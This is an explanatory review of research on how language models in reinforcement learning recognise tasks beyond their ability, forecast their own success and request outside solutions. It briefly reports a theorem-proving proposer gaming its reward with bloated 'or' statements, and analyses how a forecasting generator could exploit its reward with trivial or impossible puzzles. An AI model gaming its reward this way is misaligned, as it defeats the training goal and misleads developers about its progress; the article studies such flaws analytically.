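# How models in training recognise tasks beyond their ability and ask for outside solutions

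## Why a model that learns from its own attempts can get stuck

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program marks the answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make right answers more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It appeals to them because, unlike older fine-tuning methods, it doesn't require people to write worked solutions for the model to copy.

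A model that learns from its own correct answers has nothing to learn from on a task it never gets right. One remedy is to let the model obtain a correct solution from an outside source, such as a stronger model, a person, a search tool or a store of answers. But outside solutions take money or labour to obtain, and they are wasted on tasks the model could have worked out alone. The remedy therefore depends on recognising which tasks are both too hard for the model and worth learning from. Some work from 2025 and 2026 tries to get the model to recognise these tasks itself.

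### One task, eight attempts

In one small coding puzzle, a model is given a short Python function and an input, and has to predict what the function will return. Language models generate text partly at random, so eight runs on the same puzzle produce eight different lines of reasoning and perhaps several different answers. Each complete response is an attempt (usually called a "rollout" in the papers), and the share of correct attempts is the model's success rate on the task.

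If three of the eight answers are correct, those three each earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0, for an average of 0.375. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the eight. This gives each right answer a value of about +1.21 and each wrong one about −0.72. The update then makes the text of the right answers more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable.

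If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every difference is zero. The tokens used for those answers "change no parameter", as Koyluoglu (2026) puts it in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*. The differences are also zero when all eight answers are right, but then the model had little left to learn from the task.

Neither case is rare. Koyluoglu ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training, and on 51.4% of the problems the attempts were either all correct or all wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) includes a training log, also with eight attempts per problem, in which rewards were uniform at 58.77% of 16,882 steps, rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. Both figures combine the two cases, so they measure wasted computation better than they measure how often a model is stuck. Some of the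 rise probably comes from problems the model has learned to solve every time.

### When a task counts as beyond the model's ability

A model can fail eight times in a row at a task it sometimes solves, so eight failures are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. If the true success rate is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and eight independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^8. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43.

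| True success rate | Chance that 8 attempts all fail | Chance that 32 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.72 |

A model that solves a task 31% of the time will still fail eight attempts in a row about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, eight failures in a row therefore rule out only success rates above 31%.

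There is no clean category of impossible tasks, because a language model sampled in the ordinary way gives every string of text some probability, however tiny, and the correct answer is one of those strings. A task is "beyond its ability" in a looser sense when the success rate is so low that the attempts the training budget allows will probably not include a correct one. This depends on the size of the budget and the stage of training, since a task can be out of reach at step 10 and routine at step 150.

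Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *LatentRevise*. They gave two models 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 46.6% of the problems, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base did so on 25.8%. They then trained each model only on the problems it had not solved. For the smaller model, GRPO with eight attempts per problem lowered the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 16.05% to 14.65%, while GRPO with sixteen attempts raised it to 17.71%. Presumably the extra attempts produced correct answers that the first 32 had missed, which would mean that the model could solve some of these problems, but only rarely.

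If a model solves a task 10% of the time, eight further attempts have a 0.57 probability of producing at least one correct answer without outside help. A trainer who requests a solution after every eight failures will therefore quite often request one that a little more sampling would have produced. This is a reason to have the model forecast its success rate as well as to count its failures, provided that the forecast is reasonably accurate.

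### Getting unstuck without a helper

On some tasks, a model's success rate stays at zero however long it trains. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) give an example in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* Ten branches, each ten points long, run out from a central point. The model reads a list of the connections and has to write down the path from the centre to one named end. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never sampled a correct path. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with a plain RL algorithm and three more elaborate ones, two that give credit for individual reasoning steps and one that encourages variety among the attempts. Its success rate was still zero at the end of training with each of the four algorithms.

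Step-by-step credit, which looks like the obvious fix, fails when no attempt ever finishes correctly. A step earns credit only if it changes the chance of finishing correctly, and in this case the chance is zero both before and after the step. Prakash and Buvanesh also used more capable models to estimate the chance. This produced a signal, but the trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

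Mixing in an equal share of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points each, let the model learn those and eventually solve the hard ones too. This required no change to the RL algorithm and no outside solutions. Some other easier puzzles taught the model habits that didn't help with the hard ones. Puzzles with only two branches taught it to try two branches and stop, and puzzles with branches of only two points taught it to look the answer up in the list.

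So well-chosen practice can replace a helper, at least on a toy problem whose difficulty the experimenters can set with two parameters. On real mathematics or code, somebody has to work out which easier tasks are useful.

### Tasks the model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave that job to the model. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model both proposes and solves tasks. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program on that input and records the output, so the task has a known answer. As solver, the model may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise it is one minus the success rate, so the reward is 0.875 for a task solved in one of eight attempts and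 0.125 for a task solved in seven of eight.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a function that returns its input unchanged. Training from there raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

The reward keeps the proposer's tasks near the limit of what the solver can do, but within it. A task the solver never completes gets no reward, so the loop avoids tasks that require a method the solver doesn't have. The loop could plausibly stop making progress as a result, but whether it does is less settled than this argument implies.

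Zhao and colleagues saw their 3-billion-parameter model level off on tests resembling its training tasks, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared the trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with their starting models. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up when given many attempts, and even scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training had made good answers more frequent without adding many new ones. Chae and colleagues also found that the proposed tasks kept getting harder, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the proposer runs out of harder tasks.

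In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran self-play on the same kinds of task and estimated how much reusable structure a model could learn from the data at each stage. The estimate fluctuated instead of rising, and the solver got worse.

The clearest recorded decline is in a different system, R-Zero (2025), which has no interpreter and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran it for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model; accuracy peaked at round 4 and was falling from round 9. An analysis of R-Zero's questions in *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that many were invalid and many reworded the same task. R-Zero can also reward a wrong answer if it is the solver's most common one. The Absolute Zero Reasoner avoids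 that error by checking answers with a Python interpreter, so R-Zero's decline is only weak evidence about loops like it.

A stalled loop does not always need outside solutions. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Without supervision, the proposer learned to game its reward with bloated statements, more than 80% of which ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues tied each new problem to a theorem the solver had not yet proved, and had a copy of the model score the problems for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, without being shown any proofs, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The loop had stalled because of what the proposer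 was rewarded for, and fixing that was enough.

Still, Bailey and colleagues brought in more than 3,000 target theorems from outside, so the loop was not closed. Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop can only rework what the model's parameters already contain, and that a system should seek outside information to keep improving. They say this requires the model to recognise gaps in its knowledge, which they call "an inherently difficult research problem".

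### Self-aware RL

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already attempted this in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*. Their method, self-aware RL, keeps the two roles of the Absolute Zero Reasoner and adds a forecast and a helper. "Self-awareness" here means only that the model accurately predicts its own success rate.

In each round, the proposer, which Zhang and colleagues call the generator, writes a code-prediction task and forecasts how many of the solver's attempts will be correct. The closer the forecast is to the actual number, the larger the proposer's reward. The solver then makes its attempts, and a Python interpreter checks them. If any are correct, training continues as usual. If all are wrong, a filter determines whether to send the task to a stronger model, based partly on how hard and unfamiliar the task seems and partly on chance. If the stronger model answers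 correctly, its answer becomes training material.

The learner was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and the helper was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from the same family with roughly ten times as many parameters. Training ran for 200 steps of 64 tasks each, 12,800 in total, and the model obtained help on 157 of them. Zhang and colleagues switched the helper off for the first 50 steps because the early forecasts were too poor to act on. They use eight attempts per task in their worked example and in the generator's 0-to-8 difficulty scale, but they do not list the number among their training settings.

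Their case for the helper rests on the stagnation argument, which they state but do not test with a long run; theirs lasts only 200 steps. They also write as if the solver gets no update when all eight attempts fail. That is true of GRPO, but they use REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the average of the whole batch. By their own formula, a failed attempt scores below average whenever other attempts in the batch do better, and the update makes that attempt less likely. The solver therefore gets a signal about which answers to avoid, but not about which of the countless remaining ones is right, so the argument for supplying a solution still holds.

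The instructions to the generator also affect how often help is used. Zhang and colleagues tell it to aim for medium difficulty, a 4 or 5 out of 8. If the solver gets a task right half the time, it has only a 1 in 256 chance of failing eight times in a row. Most tasks that reach the filter are therefore harder than the generator was told to make them.

### Help to learn from and help to lean on

The 32-billion-parameter helper assists the 3-billion-parameter model only during training, so that the smaller model can later manage without it. Much of the research on when a model should ask for help aims instead to get the current task right.

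*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a system that lets a model get help during use. A cheap model works through a long job, such as fixing a software bug, and a small controller decides at certain points whether to consult an expensive model. On a set of software repairs, the cheap model alone succeeded 18% of the time and the expensive one 62%. Under ARIA's control, the pair succeeded 48% of the time, at about half the expensive model's cost. The controller learns when to consult, but neither language model learns anything, so the cheap one will need the same advice the next time it meets the same kind of bug.

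A request for an outside solution can help the model answer the current question without helping it learn, or the reverse. Looking up an obscure fact may correct the current answer but teach the model nothing it can apply elsewhere. Nobody needs the solution to a contrived puzzle, but it may teach the model a method that it goes on to use many times.

Both kinds of asking appear in earlier work. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the "reject option" for machines that classify patterns, which lets a machine decline to answer when its most probable answer is not probable enough. The designer accepts more refusals in return for fewer errors. Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied reinforcement learning agents whose teacher could give only a limited amount of advice. Sowietzki and colleagues note that the effect of such advice can depend on when the teacher gives it. Madras and colleagues (2018) developed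 "learning to defer", in which a model considers both its own uncertainty and the reliability of a human decision-maker when passing cases to that person. Self-aware RL is most similar to Torrey and Taylor's work, because in both the advice is meant to improve the learner. In self-aware RL, however, the learner's own forecast helps decide when it gets advice, whereas Torrey and Taylor left that decision to the teacher.

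## How a model predicts whether it will succeed

To get a forecast before a model attempts a task, a trainer can ask the model how likely it is to succeed, estimate its chances from its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads the task), or train it to forecast accurately. Self-aware RL uses training. The other two methods take fewer resources, and they show how well a model can forecast before anyone trains it to.

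### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model attempts six tasks and solves three. One forecaster gives every task a 50% chance of success. Another gives the three solved tasks 95%, 90% and 85%, and the three failed ones 80%, 75% and 70%.

The constant forecasts match the overall success rate exactly, but they don't show which tasks will fail. The varied forecasts average 82.5%, 32.5 points too high, but anyone who used them to get help with the three lowest-rated tasks would choose the right ones.

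Calibration is the agreement between forecasts and results. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. A model is overconfident if its forecasts are too high, and researchers often measure this as the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks that the model will solve. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. The constant forecasts have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the varied ones have an AUROC of 1. If the failed task at 80% had received 87% instead, it would outrank one of the three solved tasks. Eight of the nine pairs of a solved and a failed task would then be in the right order, for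 an AUROC of 0.89.

A trainer who requests help whenever the forecast is below 30% needs good calibration, because the overconfident forecaster in this example would never trigger a request. A trainer who instead ranks tasks and gets help with the lowest-rated ones needs only good discrimination. Self-aware RL compares each task with other recent tasks, so it can tolerate forecasts that are too high by the same amount on every task.

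### Asking the model

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they asked the model to estimate, without solving it, the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. They also warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. The model attempted the task in a separate run. They switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving their estimate.

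Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better than older and smaller ones, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence shrank and AUROC (a measure of how well a model makes this distinction) tended to rise with general ability. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

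Barkan and colleagues then tested the forecasts with notional money. They offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt so the model could learn from them. Each task had an even chance of coming from a pool every tested model had solved or a pool every tested model had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

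GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its losses, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts over time, about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling the tasks apart. This caution raised its profit because its forecasts were already better than chance at telling them apart, so the contracts it stopped accepting were mostly bad. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money by the ninth contract. No model lowered its average forecast to 50%, even though half the tasks in its history were beyond it.

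The models' decisions were reasonable given their forecasts. Each model accepted contracts when its forecast was above a fairly consistent cut-off, with some aversion to risk. The models lost money because their forecasts were too high. However, every task in the game could be solved either by all the models or by none. A model could tell these apart with a general sense of which coding tasks are hard, so the game provides little evidence of whether a model can recognise its own limits.

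In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each involve fixing a fault in a real software project. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, for example to run commands, and had to give a new forecast after every call. For most of the ten models, the forecasts didn't improve as the models became familiar with the task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues had expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would go on to solve but also grew, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their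 work than after their first tool call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Tests published in 2026 also found overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before the work began, with less information, tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, but the differences were not always significant. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, whether to solve each of 490 mathematics problems or delegate it to a stronger system. Every model chose to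 solve more problems than it answered correctly, and some chose to solve nearly all 490.

The most recent figures come from *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small models with larger ones on computer tasks in a text terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, all three lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. These results suggest that small models, which often have the most to gain from a helper, are also the worst calibrated, and the learner in self-aware RL is smaller than either 9-billion-parameter model.

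### Reading activations with a linear probe

A model's activations may contain information about its chances of success that its stated forecast leaves out. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two probabilities a model might estimate. P(True) is the probability that an answer it has already written is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that it knows the answer, estimated before it writes one. They trained a predictor of P(IK) and tested how well it generalised to other kinds of task.

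Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a particularly simple predictor on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions and recorded the activations of one layer at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then let it answer, and averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right (μ_true) and those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the two averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new question with activations h, the probe's score is

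score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far the question lies towards the "right answer" side. It isn't a probability, but a ranking is all that AUROC requires.

They trained the probe on trivia and tested it on other subjects as well. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence and trained a separate classifier to predict the model's success from the question's text alone. The table gives the AUROC range across the six models.

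| Test questions | Stated confidence | Classifier on question text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

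On trivia, the text classifier usually did slightly better than the probe. The probe did better on most other subjects, which suggests that the activations carry information about the model's own knowledge and not just about which topics tend to be hard. Some models answered "I don't know" without being invited to, and the probe gave those questions its lowest scores. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception on simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence reached 0.91 and the probe reached 0.84.

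The probe failed on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps to solve. It worked on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic itself was not the obstacle. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of question, it did reasonably well on every dataset, which shows that the activations contain a useful signal. The direction that predicts success on word problems seems to differ from the one that predicts success on trivia, so a trainer would have to fit the probe to the kind of task.

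Success on a long problem may also depend on what happens after the model has read the question, since it can understand the question and still make a mistake in its working. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Its probes predicted success with an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. But for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, success became harder to predict from the activations as the effort increased, and non-linear probes did not recover the lost accuracy. How difficult people find a problem remained easy to predict. The loss of accuracy at higher effort is a drawback for RLVR, which often trains models to reason at length.

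Training changes both a model's activations and its success rates, so a probe fitted at step 10 may be out of date by step 100. Refitting it would take little extra compute, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and the attempts made during RLVR would supply the right and wrong answers. However, they studied only finished models and did not try refitting a probe during training.

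### Rewarding accurate forecasts

For each forecast, the generator in self-aware RL earns

1 − |actual success rate − predicted success rate|.

If the model forecasts five correct attempts out of eight and the solver manages three, the reward is 0.75. Correct formatting adds 1, while a badly formatted response receives no reward.

Under this reward, the forecast that scores highest on average is the median of the possible success rates, which can be far from the mean. Suppose the generator writes a puzzle containing a trap, and there is a 60% chance that the solver falls into the trap on every attempt and a 40% chance that it never does. The mean success rate is 0.4. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.6 if the solver fails and 0.4 if it succeeds, for an average of 0.52. A forecast of 0 scores 1 if the solver fails and 0 if it succeeds, for an average of 0.60. Training therefore pushes the generator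 to forecast the more likely outcome. If the penalty were the square of the error, the forecast of 0.4 would score higher, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.60 for the forecast of 0.

The difference is small if the generator has a good idea of the success rate and is unsure only how chance will affect the eight attempts. It is large if the generator can't tell whether the task is easy or impossible. A puzzle with a 45% chance of being impossible would get a forecast of complete success, and therefore the lowest possible difficulty.

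Zhang and colleagues use the reward to measure how accurate the forecasts are. It rose from 0.2 at the first step to just over 0.6 after about 50 steps, which they take as evidence that the model had learned to judge its own ability. But a generator could get a similar reward without looking at the task. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a reward of at least 0.5, because the forecast is never wrong by more than 0.5. Always forecasting 1 gives an average reward equal to the solver's success rate, which started high in their run and settled at around 0.6. The trained generator was therefore doing about as well as one that always forecasts complete success.

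The starting value of 0.2 is also strangely low, because a generator that always gave the recommended difficulty of 4 or 5 out of 8 would earn at least 0.375. Many of the early responses were probably malformed and scored zero, in which case part of the improvement came from learning the format. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low total reward in the first few steps to an unfamiliar response template. They don't report an AUROC or a comparison with a constant forecast, so their curve doesn't show whether the generator could tell one task from another.

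Some indirect evidence supports the method. Even without the helper, self-aware RL averaged 28.0% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 22.3% for the Absolute Zero Reasoner. But the two systems reward their proposers quite differently, so the gain may not have come from better forecasts.

Judging by the formula, the generator could earn the full reward by writing trivial puzzles that the solver always gets right and forecasting eight out of eight, or by writing impossible ones and forecasting zero. Medium puzzles earn less on average, even if the generator knows the true success rate. A solver with a success rate of one half gets exactly four out of eight only 27% of the time, so the best possible forecast earns an average of 0.86. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward rules out using trivial or impossible puzzles this way, but self-aware RL discourages it only by instructing the generator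 to aim for medium difficulty.

The generator does not seem to have exploited this within 200 steps, since the solver's success rate fell during training instead of rising towards 100%. The incentive is weak (a difference of 0.14 in a total reward of up to 2) and might take longer to have an effect. An average success rate of 0.6 could also come from a mixture of trivial and impossible puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues report only the average.

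A model that doesn't choose its own tasks cannot exploit the reward in this way. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, trained models to forecast their success on a fixed set of mathematics problems. With their method, MAPR, a model attempts each problem sixteen times and separately makes eight forecasts. Each forecast covers the success rate, the length of a correct solution and the concepts it will involve. The reward for the success forecast is 0.01^|error|, which falls to 0.56 for an error of one eighth and to 0.10 for an error of one half, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is no longer a safe choice. But the incentive to bet on the more likely outcome is even stronger. In the example of the trap, a forecast of 0 earns about 0.60 and a forecast of 0.4 earns 0.12.

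With ordinary GRPO, the model kept forecasting success rates above 0.8 that it did not achieve. With MAPR, its forecasts fell sharply until about step 80 and then followed the true rate. A faster version of the method uses the forecasts from that point to skip any problem whose predicted success rate is consistently 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues report that their method matched GRPO's performance 1.28 times faster. Self-aware RL does the opposite with a task that seems impossible. MAPR doesn't return to skipped problems, so one that was too hard at step 80 stays out of training even if the model could solve it later.

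### Learning to forecast without losing the ability to solve

With prompting alone, models attempted far too many problems they couldn't solve, so Yang and colleagues trained them to read a question and choose whether to solve it or delegate it. They call this method Capability Self-Assessment. To label the training questions, they had the model attempt each one five times before this training. A mathematics question was labelled "solve" if at least one answer was correct. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three correct answers, because lucky guesses are more likely.

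A mathematics question gets the label "delegate" only if all five attempts fail, much like the condition for considering a request in self-aware RL. The labels are noisy, because a question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time still gets "solve" about two times in three.

Yang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct choice, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a rationale and a choice and earns +1 if the choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning was initially hindered because untrained Qwen3 models chose "solve" almost every time, so all sixteen responses to a question usually earned the same reward. They therefore began with only the questions on which the sixteen choices differed. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions.

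The main measure is macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for each choice. Each score combines precision (how often that choice is right when the model makes it) with recall (how often the model makes that choice when it should). Qwen3-4B would score only 0.43 on mathematics if it always chose "solve". In the table, "ability kept" is the model's accuracy at solving the questions after training, as a percentage of its accuracy before.

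| Method, with Qwen3-4B | Mathematics: macro-F1 | Mathematics: ability kept | Science: macro-F1 | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Supervised, with rationales | 0.67 | 97.3% | 0.60 | 88.6% |
| Supervised, mixed with practice at solving | 0.75 | 100.2% | 0.61 | 96.4% |
| Probe on the unchanged model | 0.71 | 100% | 0.56 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 102.8% | 0.67 | 101.5% |

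The supervised runs in the table include a written rationale before the choice. Six models trained to output only the choice kept, on average, 33.7% of their accuracy in mathematics and 19.9% in science.

Such a loss also undermines the forecasts. The bare science labels described Qwen3-4B as it was before training. As the model trained on them, its choices agreed more with the labels and less with what it could still solve. Self-aware RL avoids this problem by comparing each forecast with new attempts by the current solver.

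Reinforcement learning preserved the models' average accuracy. To check whether it also preserved their ability on individual questions, Yang and colleagues repeated the five attempts after training, and 4.5% of the labels changed. About 5.4% would change by chance between two sets of attempts by the same model.

Reinforcement learning was not the best method in every case. For Qwen3-14B on science, it scored 0.57, while supervised training with rationales scored 0.61. For Qwen3-4B on science, sampling five answers and measuring how far they agreed also did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.75 against 0.64 in the main experiment. Using agreement to decide whether to attempt a question takes a lot of compute, because the model must first make five full attempts, but in RLVR it makes those attempts anyway.

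### The model's own limits or general difficulty

A model could score well on these tests by recognising hard questions in general, without using any information about itself. The mathematics test makes this easy because it mixes school word problems with problems from a demanding competition. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among questions from the same source. Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Across the six models the drop was only 0.03 to 0.10, which means that much of the score came from telling the sources apart. A model can't do this when the questions come from a generator that writes only one kind of code puzzle.

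On Omni-MATH, a collection of mathematics problems graded by difficulty and not used in training, the trained Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. Models trained only on mathematics or science also made better choices about which of 722 Python problems to solve. The best macro-F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The trained models transferred more broadly than the trivia probe, though a general sense of difficulty could account for much of this.

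For a more direct test, Yang and colleagues used OLMoE-1B-7B, a model from a different developer. They sampled 32 solutions to each Python problem from OLMoE and from the Qwen models, then checked whether each Qwen model's choices followed its own success rate or OLMoE's. The choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant, and 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's when the model's own was held constant. They also compared the trained model with a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those that OLMoE solved least often. The trained model's macro-F1 was 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the rule's, even though the model had seen only the text of the problems.

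So the choices seem to reflect something about the particular model, but not much. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about a tenth of the variation that OLMoE's success rate leaves unexplained. Some of that tenth could still reflect general difficulty, because one other model's success rate is an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is. Averaging over several models, or comparing with a closely related model of the same size, would be a stricter test. When Yang and colleagues exchanged choices between Qwen3 models of different sizes, the share of questions accepted was almost the same in the choices trained for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, at 89.1% and 89.2%.

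Even modest self-knowledge can help a model decide where to send a question. Yang and colleagues let the small models pass mathematics questions to Qwen3-235B-A22B, which answered 86% of them correctly. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% correctly. Delegating 73 of the 490 questions raised the combined accuracy to 80%, compared with 72% for delegating the same number at random. Qwen3-1.7B went from 60% to 73% by delegating 96 questions, compared with 65% for random delegation. The choice took about half a second or less. Yang and colleagues also used the choices to select training data, and in an extension they penalised the model for each delegation.

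A router uses its forecast before anyone has attempted the question, so any ability to separate easy questions from hard ones helps. Self-aware RL uses the forecast only after every attempt has failed, which rules out nearly all the easy tasks. The forecast then has to separate a task the solver would get right one time in ten from one it would get right one time in a thousand. A forecaster could have a high AUROC over all tasks and still be unable to do this. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well their generator's forecasts distinguish among the failed tasks.

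## What perplexity adds as a sign of unfamiliarity

When every attempt at a task has failed, self-aware RL uses a novelty score as well as the forecast of difficulty. The score is meant to indicate how unfamiliar the task is to the solver. It is based on perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

### Calculating perplexity

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the three tokens of a short answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

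exp(−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9) / 3) ≈ 1.16.

If the tokens in an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.3, its perplexity is about 4.2. On average, the tokens were about as improbable as if each had been picked from 4.2 equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when every token has a probability of 1. One improbable token can largely determine the result. In this answer, the token at 0.05 accounts for 70% of the total negative log probability, from which perplexity is calculated.

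Perplexity costs almost nothing to obtain during RLVR, because the training algorithm already needs the probability of every token in the model's attempts.

### Hard tasks and unfamiliar tasks

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in writing is familiar to a small model, which has seen the method many times, but it is still hard because a single slip ruins the answer. A function full of invented names looks unfamiliar, but if it only returns its input, its output is easy to predict.

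A solution to the multiplication would mostly show the model steps it already knows, but a solution to a task that needs an algorithm it has rarely seen could teach it a method. Two failed tasks with the same forecast of difficulty may therefore differ a lot in how much the model could learn from help, and a good measure of unfamiliarity would distinguish them. Such a measure could also compensate for errors in the forecasts, if it did not make the same errors.

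### What the novelty score measures

For a task x and a response y that is |y| tokens long, Zhang and colleagues define the novelty score as

novelty(x) = −(1/|y|) Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where π is the probability that the solver, before the current update, gives to each token of the response after reading the task and the earlier tokens. This is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two example answers would score 0.14 and 1.44. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the tasks, but it does shrink the gaps between very surprising ones.

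The formula takes the task description x as given and scores the response y. It therefore doesn't measure whether the solver is "more confused about the task description", which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score. To measure how surprising the description is, they would have to average over the tokens of x instead.

The paper defines y as the solver's response, so the score presumably applies to one of the solver's own failed attempts. It doesn't specify which attempt, or whether the score is averaged over all of them. The score could instead apply to the correct answer, which the Python interpreter has already produced, but nothing in the paper's description suggests this.

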